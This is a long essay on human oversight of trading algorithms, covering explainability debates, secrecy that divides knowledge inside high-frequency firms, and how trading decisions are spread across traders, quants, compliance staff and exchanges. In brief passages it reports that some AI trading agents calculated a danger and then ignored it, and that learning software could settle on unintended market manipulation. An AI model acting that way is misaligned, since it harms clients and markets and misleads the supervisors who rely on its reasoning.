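In *The virtue of simplicity*, Hansen (2020) studied how quants, who design trading strategies with mathematics and statistics, cope with this. He found that they were fond of Ockham's razor, the principle that one should not add things unnecessarily, and used it as a rule of thumb to keep their models manageable.

For these quants, understanding a model, or having a "feel" for it, meant grasping its basic logic and being able to interpret its output. They did not expect to explain every detail of a learning algorithm. A quant might know, for example, that a model tends to buy after sharp falls in calm markets, without knowing why it bought 12 contracts rather than 10 at 10:42. Knowing the general pattern would be enough to make him suspicious if the model started buying after sharp rises.

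The pressure to make money can weaken this caution. At a London conference in spring 2018, someone asked a data scientist from a Dutch clearing bank why his team had run so few tests on its model. He replied, "because it works. And I have deadlines too!" Hansen's evidence is mostly what quants told him about their principles, so it does not show how simple their models were in practice.

### Four reasons for simplicity

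Quants and traders want simple models for several reasons, and a model that satisfies one may fail another.

The most technical reason is overfitting, which happens when a model fits chance patterns in its training data that won't last. A model with 12 adjustable numbers can usually match 12 monthly returns exactly, even if the returns came from coin tosses. Hansen and Borch (2021), in *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance*, analysed 45 interviews with people who applied machine learning in finance, and 12 of them raised this problem. The usual test is to try the model on data that wasn't used to train it. That test doesn't require understanding the model, so overfitting alone is a weak reason to demand an explanation.

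A better reason to want an explainable model is that its faults are easier to find. A quant at an American hedge fund told Hansen and Borch that linear regression would always be around because it was intuitive, whereas with a neural network of ten or more layers "you cannot keep track". A linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results, so a trader can calculate beforehand how the model will respond to a fall in prices. In a neural network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others. Some people in the business doubted that anyone understood these models. A software developer who had worked at a Chicago high-frequency firm compared the firm's attempts at machine learning to a coin toss.

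Firms also have to answer to clients and regulators. A quant at a large British hedge fund described a model that had done "fantastically well" on ten years of past data and was the best his team had ever built. Senior management refused to trade on it because nobody could explain where its predictions came from. The investment firms Man Group and BlackRock also shelved models they found too opaque, according to Hansen and Borch.

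The same concern persists. Axyon AI's *The AI explainability debate* (2026) reports that Martin Lueck, co-founder of the investment firm Aspect Capital, told the Financial Times he would not stake his firm's reputation on a trade that a model could not explain. Axyon, which sells artificial intelligence to investors, thinks Lueck is too influenced by the black-box models of the 1990s. A firm that trades only its own money has no clients to satisfy, and Hansen and Borch found a small number of firms fully committed to complex models.

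Finally, an explanation can give a trader the confidence to keep running a model that is losing money. The American quant said that a trader who did not understand a model "would never put money on it". Such a trader would probably also be quick to withdraw money after a loss.

The imaginary strategy that loses money on most days shows when such confidence is justified. Suppose a trader is still 80 percent sure the strategy is sound after 20 losing days in a row. He also knows why it should make money and can check whether that reason still holds. If a sound strategy would pass this check 90 percent of the time and a broken one 30 percent, a pass should make him 92 percent sure and a failure only 36 percent. A failure would be much stronger evidence than the 20 losses were. If he had a reason but no way to check it, he should stay 80 percent sure, even if he felt much calmer.

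*Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, a review of modelling across the sciences, treats simplicity as a stand-in for several qualities, including accuracy and ease of interpretation, and concludes that more complex models are sometimes essential (2025). The British fund may have turned down its most accurate model for one it could explain. That could be a reasonable choice, but the benefit would have been accountability rather than better predictions.

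### The case for complexity

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity*, reject the textbook advice to use as few parameters as possible. Their published article, *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), offers a proof that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations. Bryan Kelly works at Yale and at the investment firm AQR, so he has both an academic and a commercial interest in the answer.

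In one test, they forecast the American stock market a month ahead from 15 variables, such as the previous month's return. They turned these into as many as 12,000 "features", each the sine or cosine of a random mixture of the 15. Although the model was trained on only 12 months of data at a time, a strategy based on its forecasts performed well in months outside the training data.

A model like this can fit its 12 months of data perfectly in infinitely many ways. The method chooses the fit whose coefficients, the numbers that multiply the features, have the smallest sum of squares.

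A much simpler case shows why this can help. Suppose there is one training month, in which the market returned 2 percent and every feature equalled 1. With P features, the smallest coefficients that fit are each 2 percent divided by P. Now suppose that in a new month each feature is randomly 1 or −1. The typical size of the forecast is then:

2 percent / √P

With one feature, the model forecasts a gain or loss of 2 percent. The typical forecast shrinks to 0.2 percent with 100 features and 0.02 percent with 10,000. The largest model fits the past perfectly, but its forecasts are close to zero in unfamiliar conditions. If three-quarters of its features match the training month, it forecasts 1 percent. Adding features therefore makes the model's forecasts smaller in unfamiliar conditions, whereas someone worried about overfitting would expect them to be larger.

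### What the 12,000 features were doing

At least six papers have challenged the result, according to the news article *AQR's hard to believe study spurs clash* (2025). Nagel's *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025) is the most useful of these for a supervising trader because it explains what the model does.

Nagel shows that, with so many features, the forecast is a weighted average of the 12 returns in the training data. The weights depend on how similar each past month is to the current one, approximately according to this formula:

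similarity = exp(−2d²)

Here d is the distance between the 15 variables in the two months. A distance of 0.5 gives a similarity of 0.61, and a distance of 1 gives 0.14. Most of the variables change slowly, so the latest months are usually the most similar and get the most weight. The model therefore tends to buy after the market has risen, a strategy that investors call momentum. When the variables become volatile, the months are less similar, the weights shrink, and the model takes a smaller position.

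Nagel tested whether the model had learned this strategy from the data by altering the returns so that falls tended to follow rises. If it had, it should have changed its strategy, but it kept following momentum and did badly. He also removed most of the predictive information from the 15 variables while preserving how slowly they changed and how volatile they were, and the model performed nearly as well as before.

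Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* that the gains instead arose because the original model did not subtract each feature's average, which made its forecasts resemble the market's average past return. When they subtracted the averages, the model's forecasting power disappeared.

They also argue that counting parameters is a poor way to measure complexity. Researchers often add a penalty that pushes a model's coefficients toward zero. A model with 1,000 features and an enormous penalty does little more than forecast the average return, so it is effectively simpler than a model with 15 features and no penalty. A quant who applies Ockham's razor by counting inputs could therefore choose the more complex model.

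Malamud and Kelly (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the challenges have little bearing on their theory or findings, and they too distinguish nominal from effective complexity. Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, takes a middle position, finding that complex models can usually beat a forecast of zero if the penalty is large enough, and that a weaker signal calls for a larger penalty. If the signal weakens after training, the damage grows with the number of features, a serious drawback in markets, where the links between predictors and returns often change.

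Nagel's altered returns are the strongest evidence in this dispute, because he changed the pattern the model was supposed to have learned. But he focused on the extreme case of 12 months of data and no added penalty. A high-frequency firm can collect millions of observations in a day, so his result does not show that such a firm's complex models learn nothing.

His paper is also a good example of a useful explanation. A supervisor who knows that the model follows recent returns can expect losses in a market that keeps reversing, and can cut the model's position limit. The supervisor could not predict when the model will fail from knowing only that it has 12,000 features.

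### Explaining a neural network

Few trading models are the subject of an academic paper, so firms usually have to explain them themselves. In *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, Borch and Min (2022) studied how one firm tried to explain the predictions of its deep neural network. They found that the work involved thinking of the machine partly in human terms and of people partly in machine terms. They compared the result to companionship between humans and other species.

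The comparison to a dog fits Hansen's idea of a feel for the model. An owner can often predict what a dog will do without knowing how its brain works. But the owner learns this over years with the same dog, while a firm can retrain its network overnight and leave the trader's feel for it out of date.

Firms can also use software that explains a prediction after the model has made it. CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* contrasts these tools with models that people can interpret directly, such as decision trees. One common tool, SHAP, divides a forecast among the model's inputs. Each input's share is the average change in the forecast from adding that input, calculated across every possible order of adding the inputs.

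Such a division can hide the logic that a supervisor needs. Suppose two models forecast the following price rises, in ticks:

| Conditions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | 0 | 0 |
| More bids than offers | 2 | 0 |
| Heavy trading | 2 | 0 |
| Both conditions | 4 | 4 |

When both conditions hold, the method attributes two ticks to each condition in both models. If trading becomes light, Model A still forecasts a rise of two ticks and Model B forecasts none. A trader who saw only the explanations would have no reason to expect this difference. The trader could discover it by changing the inputs one at a time in a simulator, which is closer to how people get a feel for a model.

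Svetlova and Arnoldi's *The end of theory?* (2026) found a similar gap in 22 interviews across the finance industry. Several interviewees said they had dealt with the problem of explanation by using tools of this kind. But another described credit models that gave "length of employment" as a reason without indicating whether the applicant had been in the job too long or not long enough, so applicants had to guess.

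### Reassurance or a change of plan

People in finance also fill such gaps with stories. One of Svetlova and Arnoldi's interviewees said that people could take whatever "economic intuition story" they wanted from the results. A developer of trading software remarked, somewhat sarcastically, that traders would often treat a product's compliance with regulations as an excuse to rely on it heavily. In *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?*, Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) argue that research on explainable AI serves partly to absorb criticism and make AI easier to accept.

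Explanations in plain English can mislead in the same way. Some of the AI agents that Barton and colleagues studied calculated a danger and then ignored it. A supervisor who read only the calculation might have thought they were careful.

Yet the demand for explanations clearly affects some decisions. It kept the British hedge fund's best model out of the market. The evidence for its effects is weaker once a model starts trading. None of these studies measured whether traders with a good explanation stopped faulty algorithms sooner, or left sound ones alone for longer, than traders without one.

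In some jobs, people can act on an opaque model because they have another way to check it. Hansen and Borch describe a clearing bank that used a neural network to look for unusual trading by its clients, among eight to ten million transactions a day. If a client that normally made one trade a second suddenly made 10,000, the head of the risk team would phone the client to ask whether something was wrong. He did not need to know how the network had picked out the trades, because the client could tell him what had happened. A trader supervising his own firm's neural network has nobody to ask about its decisions, except perhaps the quants who built it.

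In *Trading Beyond Understanding*, a 2026 book based on more than a decade of fieldwork, Borch calls the new systems "trading automatons" and describes them as increasingly opaque to their own designers. In a 2024 Bank of England survey that Svetlova and Arnoldi cite, 34 percent of financial firms said they completely understood the AI they used, and 46 percent said they partly did. The survey covered much more than trading, and firms rated their own understanding.

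Some firms have responded by using AI less. One bank gave up building AI models to make credit decisions and went back to written rules, leaving the complicated cases to people. Another response is to put hard limits on an opaque algorithm, which work whether or not anyone can explain it. A cap of 500 contracts will stop a faulty algorithm at that point, but it gives the supervisor no reason to stop it sooner. Borch thinks such limits are important but hard to set for a system that nobody understands. In *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading*, he treats this difficulty as a problem of delegated authority.

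## Divided knowledge inside high-frequency trading firms

A trader may be unable to explain an algorithm because it uses machine learning, or because the firm has deliberately kept some of the algorithm's rules from him. Lange (2016), in *Organizational Ignorance*, studied how five high-frequency firms kept such rules from their traders. Her visits lasted from a few hours to six weeks, and she drew on 82 interviews with traders and others in the business, including compliance officers, lawyers and technology suppliers.

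The firms were afraid that others would copy their algorithms. A very fast algorithm has to be simple, which makes it easy to rebuild elsewhere, and someone can download a firm's code in a few minutes. Ken Griffin, who runs the trading firm Citadel, said it was shocking how many important ideas would fit into two sentences.

A former employee can also harm a firm without copying anything. In 2015 Bloomberg reported that a rival had used an algorithm to place futures orders it did not intend to fill, which led Citadel's software to make losing trades. According to Lange, the traders responsible had once worked at Citadel and knew how its algorithms would react to certain price moves.

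### "That I don't know"

Most of the traders Lange visited had fitted filters to their screens so that only someone sitting directly in front could read their code. At some firms, walls divided the desks. She heard no sounds announcing completed trades, which would have told neighbours who was winning or losing. By contrast, the manager of the bank trading room that Beunza and Stark studied had kept monitors low so that his traders could see each other.

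When Lange sat beside traders and asked about their work, they often answered, "That I don't know." At first she suspected them of hiding things. Then a lawyer who advised high-frequency trading firms on protecting their secrets told her that the traders might really not know. One trader confirmed this. He knew in theory what should be in the "black box", the software that ran the strategy, but he could not have coded it himself.

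Traders sometimes claimed to know less than they did. One trader insisted on turning off the screen with his code before the researcher sat down, because he did not want colleagues to see him showing it to her. Later, when everyone else had gone home, he explained in detail how he had built his system and told her there was nothing more to it. The answer "I don't know" is therefore weak evidence of what a trader knew. There is better evidence of how the firms divided the work, because managers, traders and the lawyer all described it.

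### Horizontal and vertical teams

A strategy usually starts with a trader, who expresses an idea as a mathematical formula. Developers turn the formula into code and may also build the black box that runs it. A separate risk and capital team then keeps orders within price limits, catches typing errors, and sets the loss at which the system must stop trading.

In what Lange calls the horizontal model, the trader and the developers work out the strategy together, and all of them can read the source code and follow every step from the formula to the order. This is efficient because each person knows what the others need, but any of them could take the whole strategy to a competitor. A lawyer called this "multiple points of exit for intellectual property". Firms took that risk only if their strategies were so complicated that a rival would struggle to use them.

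The fastest firms, whose code is short, mostly used a vertical model. A developer there might work for several traders and see only fragments of each strategy. Traders told developers enough to write the code, but not the whole idea. One chief executive said, "I can silo, using code passes, each of the individuals."

A trader at a firm that divides knowledge said that nobody could steal "the entire lot". He compared the work to "trying to do a jigsaw with no picture in it". A developer knows that one piece has to fit another, but not what the finished puzzle should look like. The trader admitted that this was less efficient than the horizontal model. Other interviewees complained that traders and developers could not learn from each other, so the firm did not build up knowledge. Dividing knowledge also creates a risk for supervision, because two pieces of code can fit together perfectly and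 still do something the trader never wanted.

Some firms mixed the two models, or let people see more of the code the longer they stayed. Lange does not count how many firms used each arrangement.

Secrecy was useful for more than preventing theft. One chief executive told her that he kept his traders ignorant of each other's work so that they would not all adopt the same strategy. This was sensible, because if every trader copied the most successful one, the firm would have one large bet instead of several different ones. Dividing the code also made it easier to find out who had worked on a part that failed.

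Managers sometimes lacked knowledge about their firms' trading too. A partner at a technology supplier said that some heads of trading knew which products an algorithm traded but not how it traded them. At the end of Lange's stay in New York, the chief executive of a firm she had studied invited her to his home, asked her to switch off her recorder, and asked what she had learned from his traders. He said they would never reveal their intentions to him.

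### Job interviews as intelligence

These traders found it nearly impossible to learn what the person at the next desk was doing, but they could question people from other firms. Lange watched one team interview a programmer, who sat surrounded by a circle of traders. They asked about his education and experience, then whom he was coding for, which order types that firm used, how long it held its positions, and what co-location services it had. He answered some of the questions but did not know all the answers. He had "knitted together the whole system", but he could not read all of its code.

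The head of algorithmic trading, who oversaw the recruitment, told her that job interviews were the only real way to learn what other firms were doing. Each side revealed as much as it felt comfortable with.

Traders also used technical methods to study their competitors. In *The noisy motions of instruments*, Lange quotes one whose first job in the business was to build a detector for iceberg orders, which show the market only part of their size. But such a detector works from orders and trades, so it cannot show that a rival has a faster connection, uses an unfamiliar order type or pays lower exchange fees, which is what the interviewers most wanted to know.

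Contracts did little to stop the questions. The candidate thought he had once signed a non-disclosure agreement, but that it had probably expired. The head of algorithmic trading interrupted to say it was unenforceable anyway. A lawyer who used to run a high-frequency firm explained that theft is hard to prove, and that by the time a firm proves it, someone else is already using the strategy. He thought it better to put a screen between two desks so that neither trader could see anything of the other's to take.

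The interviews with job candidates probably helped traders choose equipment and design algorithms, but they were of little use for supervision, because traders could not tell from a candidate's account of his old firm why an algorithm at their own firm was currently losing money.

### What nobody in the room knows

Firms create only some of a trader's ignorance. In *The distribution of ignorance on financial markets*, Souleles (2019) classifies what computerised stock traders say they do not know. Souleles argues that ignorance and bias come from history and local culture, not only from the basic features of the human mind that economists and psychologists often cite, so traders in a different kind of market would be ignorant of different things.

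By comparison, the options traders in his *Why would you buy an electric car on jetski friday* had few secrets from each other, and told their colleagues more or less constantly what they were doing and seeing. But most of the other participants in their market were automated and anonymous. When a politician spoke about interest rates or a trade war, share-index futures moved almost at once and individual shares followed. The team could not tell whether hedge funds, central banks or software trained to react to the news had started the move.

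The team called one version of this "Jetski Friday" and had T-shirts made. If the market was down, an official would appear on the news, usually on a Friday, and say something vaguely reassuring. Prices would then rise, and Americans could supposedly buy jet skis with the gains in their retirement accounts.

Removing the walls at Lange's firms would not have ended this kind of ignorance, but the ignorance makes the walls more harmful. A trader who sees an unexpected loss has to decide whether the market or the firm's own software caused it, and he may know little about either.

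### One fault, three partial views

According to Svetlova and Arnoldi, researchers who study ignorance ask who does not know what, in what way they do not know it, and what effect this has. A hypothetical fault at a vertically organised firm shows how much the answers matter.

Suppose a market-making algorithm should return to a position of zero by selling whatever it buys. Three desks share the component that counts completed trades, and a developer changes it overnight. The new version mistakenly counts only the first of two purchases that arrive in the same thousandth of a second. Purchases almost never arrive that close together in a calm market, so the component passes its tests.

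The next day, prices fall and sellers rush to trade. The algorithm buys ten contracts in two simultaneous trades, one of six and one of four. It counts only the six, sells six, and records a position of zero, but the firm still owns four. If this happens every six seconds, the firm owns 200 uncounted contracts after five minutes. At $50 per point per contract, it loses $10,000 for each point the price falls.

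| | Trader | Developer | Risk and capital team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can see | A position of zero, but losses that grow as the price falls | The code that counts trades | A position of 200, from the exchange's records |
| Knows | The position should be close to zero | The component changed overnight, and three desks use it | The desk's limit is 500 |
| Does not know | The true position, or that the code has changed | That anything is wrong | That the position should be close to zero |
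| Can stop | His own algorithm | Nothing | The algorithms on all three desks |

The trader sees the clearest sign of a problem because he is losing money as the price falls, which cannot happen with the position of zero shown on his screen. He can stop his algorithm at once, but the firm would still hold 200 contracts that his screen does not show. To learn that he has contracts to sell, he has to tell the risk team that the position should be zero, and the team has to tell him that it is 200.

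The developer needs the times of the uncounted trades, which would show that each arrived at the same time as another. The risk team needs the developer to tell them that two other desks use the same component, so that they can stop those desks' algorithms too.

None of these messages reveals a strategy, so a firm could keep its code divided and still deal with the fault if its staff knew whom to ask. But the trader may not know who wrote the component or that anyone else uses it, and the algorithm buys another 40 contracts for each minute he spends finding out. The risk team's automatic limit would stop the algorithm only after it had been buying for twelve and a half minutes.

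In a horizontal team, the person who changed the component might sit beside the trader and guess the cause immediately. This helps but doesn't guarantee a fix. When Knight Capital's system failed, its technology staff had access to the code and still made the problem worse.

Keeping the desks from talking to each other does more harm in this case than restricting access to the code. Traders on the other two desks may be seeing the same strange losses, and if they could compare screens, they would soon suspect a common cause. Teamwork helped to catch most of the near misses that Reader analysed, so a firm that discourages its traders from talking loses some of that protection.

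### Where knowing the behaviour is not enough

Seyfert would reply that the trader could notice the fault and stop the algorithm without reading any code, because he knew how it should behave. This reply is weaker once the algorithm is off, because the trader then has to decide when he can safely restart it, and he could easily choose the wrong precaution. For instance, he might cut the algorithm's position limit from 100 contracts to 20. That would not fix the hidden position, because the algorithm would compare the new limit with the same false count. He needs the developer to tell him that the count is wrong, though he still does not need to read the code.

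The operator's knowledge of the algorithm's behaviour can also go out of date without his noticing. He learned what to expect from the old component, and nobody told him about the new one. Seyfert, following Bainbridge, gives the operator the job of catching mistakes that the designers overlooked. An operator can do that only if he knows what the designers intended and when they have changed something. A head of trading who knows only which products the algorithm trades may know neither, whereas a trader who invented the strategy at least knows what was intended.

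Seyfert would probably accept that supervisors have such gaps in their knowledge. In *On studying algorithms ethnographically*, Lange, Lenglet and Seyfert (2018) call financial algorithms "objects of ignorance" and argue that both researchers and the people who work with them find them hard to know.

The former Citadel employees could exploit the firm's algorithms because they knew how the algorithms would react, which is the same knowledge Seyfert wants a supervisor to have. A firm that fears its own traders has a reason to restrict this knowledge, even though a trader who can predict an algorithm well is also the most likely to notice when it goes wrong. One compromise is to show people more of the code the longer they stay, but then the newest traders know the least about the software they supervise.

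## Who makes the trading decisions now

A pit trader who risked his own money decided for himself what to trade, at what price, how much, and when to quit. In algorithmic trading, as defined in EU law quoted by the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse, a computer algorithm now makes much the same decisions, such as whether to start an order, and its timing, price or quantity. But this definition covers only the last step. People decide beforehand what the algorithm may do, and at firms that separate their staff into compartments, several people share those decisions.

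### One firm's decisions, module by module

Automated Trading Desk (ATD) began trading by computer near Charleston, South Carolina, in 1989. At its peak it bought or sold almost one in ten shares traded in the United States. *A Material Political Economy* (MacKenzie, 2016) reconstructs its history from interviews and from co-founder David Whitcomb's frank letters to shareholders.

Whitcomb, a finance professor who had helped build a formula for predicting horse races, designed a similar one for shares and faxed it from New York to two student programmers. The formula predicted a share's price 30 seconds ahead, partly from the sizes of the best bid and the best offer. Separate modules tracked the firm's position, worked out how to trade on the prediction, and sent or cancelled the orders. In the first version, Whitcomb guessed how much weight each input deserved, so the computer's predictions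 depended on his judgement.

A later model predicted whether a price would rise, fall or stay the same, and estimated how certain the prediction was. With normal certainty, the system could leave an order waiting in the book. It needed high certainty to trade at once, which cost more. A screen trader chooses between waiting and trading at once for every order, while ATD's staff made that choice in advance by defining the two levels of certainty.

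Many of ATD's later algorithms came from employees who both traded and programmed. The firm also borrowed ideas from people who traded by hand, including the prediction technique that rescued it when its profits nearly vanished in 1994. In the first quarter of 2001, ATD traded about 55 million shares a day at a profit of almost 0.9 cents per share, or a little under $500,000 a day.

Having the same person trade and program could be dangerous. During a later effort to make the system faster, a young trader-programmer who was updating an algorithm swapped a plus sign and a minus sign. The program should have kept its position close to zero, but it doubled the position repeatedly. He pressed the red stop button after 52 seconds, and by then ATD had lost $3 million. Risk controls would have caught the error sooner, but the firm had removed them to save time. He had about as much independence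 as a pit trader, since he changed the algorithm, ran it and stopped it himself.

### Where each decision sits

Most firms that researchers and regulators have described since then divide these decisions among more people. The table combines evidence from different firms and years, so it does not describe any single firm.

| Decision | Who makes it now | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What strategy to follow | A trader or quant, or software that derives a strategy from data | Borch describes both in ScienceNordic |
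| Which markets to trade | Trading staff, with the approval of other departments | FCA: many algorithms needed approval from a wide range of business areas |
| At what price | A model that quants and developers build, with settings the trader may adjust | MacKenzie on ATD's pricing module; Seyfert on traders who widen spreads |
| How much | Software, within limits from the trader and the risk staff | MacKenzie on ATD's position module; Lange on risk and capital teams |
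| With whom, and in what order | The exchange, through its matching rules | Pardo-Guerra on the engineers who built electronic exchanges |
| Whether a changed algorithm may run | Developers, compliance staff and senior managers, depending on the firm | FCA: some firms sent every change to a senior manager |
| When to quit | An automatic limit, the supervising trader or the head of trading | MacKenzie on the 52-second loss; Min and Borch on Tyler Capital |

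The evidence is strongest for approvals, because firms have to document them for regulators. It is weaker for price and quantity, where traders may have a setting on their screens but seldom change it. Pit traders' independence also had limits, since the exchange fixed the smallest price step and the clearing firm that guaranteed their trades could stop them trading if they took too much risk.

### What the exchange decides

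In a pit, a broker could choose whom to trade with and ignore people he disliked. An electronic exchange usually gives priority to the best price and then to the earliest order, a rule that engineers had to write into software. *Automating Finance* (2019), by the sociologist Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra, is a history of these engineers that centres on the London Stock Exchange. He argues that the exchange's members had regarded them as support staff, but that they gradually came to shape how the market worked. Their decisions apply to every trader who uses the system.

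The change also took away the privilege New York Stock Exchange specialists had of delaying electronic orders. In ATD's early years, its software decided when to trade and sent orders to the specialists, who might execute them at once. But a specialist could set up his terminal so that nothing happened until he pressed "enter", which let him wait for a more profitable moment.

Regulators also influence prices by setting the smallest amount by which a price can change. Until 2001 most American shares traded in sixteenths of a dollar. A market maker who bought and sold 1,000 shares at the narrowest spread earned $62.50. After the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required pricing in cents, the spread on most heavily traded shares fell to one cent, and the same trades earned $10. MacKenzie concludes that people could no longer make a living as market makers in these shares. The change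 also hurt ATD, although Whitcomb had campaigned for it.

In *Constructing Envelopes*, Marti, Lawrence and Steele examine how Americans built rules and norms around high-frequency trading between 2009 and 2016. They read 1,512 newspaper articles and the transcripts of nine congressional hearings, and interviewed 29 people. In their account, politicians and commentators first made the speed of trading a question of fairness to small investors. From 2010, a group of reformers showed how exchanges were helping the fastest firms. Regulators took up that view after 2014 and increased their oversight.

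In 2011 Haim Bodek, a reformer who had headed Trading Machines, told the SEC that exchanges were giving high-frequency firms preferential order types. An order type is a set of instructions that the exchange's software follows. For example, the software changes the price of a "price-slide" order according to prices at other exchanges, so a trader who picks one leaves part of the pricing decision to the exchange's rule. Bodek had lost money by using the wrong order types. Another reformer, Brad Katsuyama, opened a rival trading venue, IEX, with a short built-in delay and no special order types.

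Marti and colleagues call the result an "envelope", a boundary that limits what goes into an algorithm and what comes out of it. Its advantage is that nobody has to understand the code. The idea explains well why so much of the pressure fell on exchanges instead of traders. However, the study follows people who argued about high-frequency trading in public, so it offers little evidence about how the new rules changed decisions inside firms.

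### Compliance officers in the trading room

In *What is an algorithm?*, Coombs (2016) studied a 2013 German law that required firms to label each order with a number identifying the algorithm that generated it. The labels were meant to help exchanges investigate suspicious trading. The law drew largely on draft EU rules, according to the regulator BaFin. In 2014 and 2015, Coombs interviewed 20 people, including regulators, exchange staff and compliance officers, who make sure that a firm follows the law. Several interviewees said that traders used to brush compliance officers off.

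The regulators had to decide what counted as one algorithm. Some firms thought it was a whole strategy, and others a single "if… then" instruction. The regulators settled on the complete sequence of automatic steps that leads to an order. If one piece of software finds an opportunity and another chooses the quantity, the two count as one algorithm and get one number. The firm needs a new number if it reverses the two steps or makes any "material change" to a parameter, such as the product or the order volume.

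The rule did not define "material", so firms had to define it themselves. One firm had issued four numbers since it began to comply, while another issued thousands a year. Some large firms had a formula for deciding whether a change was material, or gave programmers examples of changes that needed permission. At one firm, compliance officers sat in the trading room and watched traders modify their code. A trader who thought a change was not material had to explain why.

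This rule is the clearest case of authority moving away from the desk, because it affects the trader's own settings. If he wants to raise the order volume, someone whose pay doesn't depend on the profit can now ask him for a reason. The rule probably improved traders' understanding too, since they had to explain what they had known only from practice. Regulators had been alarmed to find people at some firms who could say little more about an algorithm than "I push this button. Full stop."

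But Coombs heard about this new power mainly from the people who had gained it, and he calls his findings tentative. Some smaller firms hardly complied. The rule's value to the exchanges is also uncertain. Markets Media's *German Regulator Warns on Algo Tagging* reports that soon after the rule took effect in 2014, Karsten Hiestermann, an exchange supervisor in the state of Hessen, admitted that "the quality of surveillance suffered". The exchange staff whom Coombs interviewed some months later found the numbers useful, so the early trouble may have passed, though these staff had helped to design the rule.

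A decade later, compliance officers' influence still varied widely between firms. In its 2025 review of ten firms, the FCA found that some had compliance staff who knew the technology well and challenged developers on how an algorithm would behave. Others had staff who knew too little to question the traders, or who barely understood the controls on orders. Some firms checked whether anyone had wrongly classed a change as immaterial, while a few had no written definition of "material".

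All ten firms had adequate controls on orders before they left the firm, but in some cases it was unclear who was responsible for those controls. This matters for supervision because a trader who thinks a limit is wrong has to know whom to ask. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required two of the firms to formally attest to their progress.

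### Managers who control through models

Senior managers cannot watch every trade, so they use numbers to control people who know more about the trading than they do. Daniel Beunza examines this kind of control in *Taking the Floor* (2019), which returns to the Wall Street trading room that Bob managed from a desk among his traders. Elsewhere, according to Beunza, banks increasingly relied on financial models to judge traders and limit their risks. A trader who thought a model treated him unfairly could feel less obligation to the bank and look for ways around the limit.

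Beunza's close observation is stronger evidence for his account of Bob's room than for his wider claim about Wall Street, but the mechanism is plausible. A risk model may give the same figure for two positions even when the trader knows that one is much safer. A manager on the floor can listen to the trader's reasons, but a manager who sees only the figure may cut both positions.

Borch analyses the same difficulty as a principal-agent problem, which arises when one person (the principal) delegates decisions to another (the agent) whose interests differ. His example in ScienceNordic is Nick Leeson, whose unauthorized trades in Singapore destroyed the British bank Barings in 1995. Leeson wanted a bonus, while the bank carried the risk of his trades. The usual remedies are to tie the agent's pay to the principal's interests, give precise instructions, and monitor whether the agent follows them.

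The people who write an algorithm's rules have interests of their own, even though the algorithm has none. Borch reports that firms often make their trading teams compete, and that managers then struggle to keep track of what each team is building. Two teams' algorithms may even trade with each other, which can lose money and break the law.

Borch argues from his 213 interviews that machine learning changes the problem because the software now produces the trading rules. A firm cannot offer the software a bonus or threaten to dismiss it. The software might also arrive at a profitable but illegal strategy that nobody intended, such as a form of market manipulation. The firm still has some control because its quants choose what the training rewards, which works a little like a contract. But it's hard to write a goal that excludes every kind of misconduct, and harder to check the result when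 nobody can explain the model.

### The models at Two Sigma

A recent case shows how much a single quant can decide without permission. Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, used models to forecast prices and traded for its clients on those forecasts. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) sets out the civil charges against Jian Wu, who built some of the models. The SEC alleges that he secretly altered at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023, and that after his changes they largely copied forecasts the firm already had, although he had told the firm that they made original ones.

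When one model copies another, a firm can end up buying more of a share without learning anything new about it. Suppose a firm averages three forecasts for a share. One model predicts a rise of 3 percent and the other two predict no change, so the average is 1 percent. If someone makes the third model copy the first, the average becomes 2 percent, and a firm that buys in proportion to the forecast will buy twice as much. The SEC estimates that the harm to certain clients was at least $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid.

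Criminal prosecutors also allege that the firm had approved the models before Wu changed their parameters, and that he received about $23 million for a single year (*Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). Wu was a fugitive when the office announced the charges in September 2025.

The SEC had also faulted Two Sigma's controls, and in January 2025 the firm agreed to pay $90 million to settle charges that it had known of weaknesses in its models for years without properly fixing them. The people who approved the models were formally responsible for deciding how the firm would trade, but if the allegations are true, whoever could change a parameter unnoticed afterwards actually made that decision.

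The case also complicates the usual advice to align interests through pay. The firm rewarded a modeller for forecasts that seemed original and successful, and he allegedly faked both qualities. ATD had rewarded people more collectively, giving every employee shares or options, and Whitcomb recalled that some secretaries retired as millionaires. Collective rewards give each person less reason to inflate their own results, but also less reward for a good idea.

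### A missing trader or a larger team

Since the Two Sigma models, firms have given software a larger part in deciding what strategy to try, which is the earliest decision. In *Monsters in the deep?*, from May 2024, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, described trading agents based on deep learning as a future risk rather than something he already saw in the market. In July 2025 the investment manager Man Group told Bloomberg that an AI system it calls AlphaGPT was proposing, programming and testing trading signals, though people still decided which ones to use. By June 2026, the announcement of Borch's new book described firms as building models that generate the strategies themselves.

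Man Group's arrangement leaves people with a veto, but its effectiveness depends on how they use it. Someone who reviews five signals a month can question each one, while someone who receives 500 will have to rely on test results, which the same system may have produced. The AI agents in the trial that Barton and colleagues describe placed trades themselves, but they worked for individual users, so the trial is not evidence about professional trading desks.

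One can conclude that the trading desk no longer has authority over trading decisions. On this view, the pit trader's job has gone, though people still use the title out of habit. A trader now looks after a product that quants designed and may need permission to change it. He works within limits that the risk staff set, on an exchange whose engineers decided how orders are matched.

Alternatively, traders may still make the decisions, but the word "trader" now covers more people. American regulation supports this reading. Since January 2017 FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, has required the people mainly responsible for designing a share-trading algorithm to register as "securities traders" and pass the traders' exam. In FINRA's own example, a head trader describes the strategy he wants and a lead developer oversees the programming. Both must register, but the programmers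 under the lead developer need not. The rule does not cover futures, or firms outside FINRA's membership.

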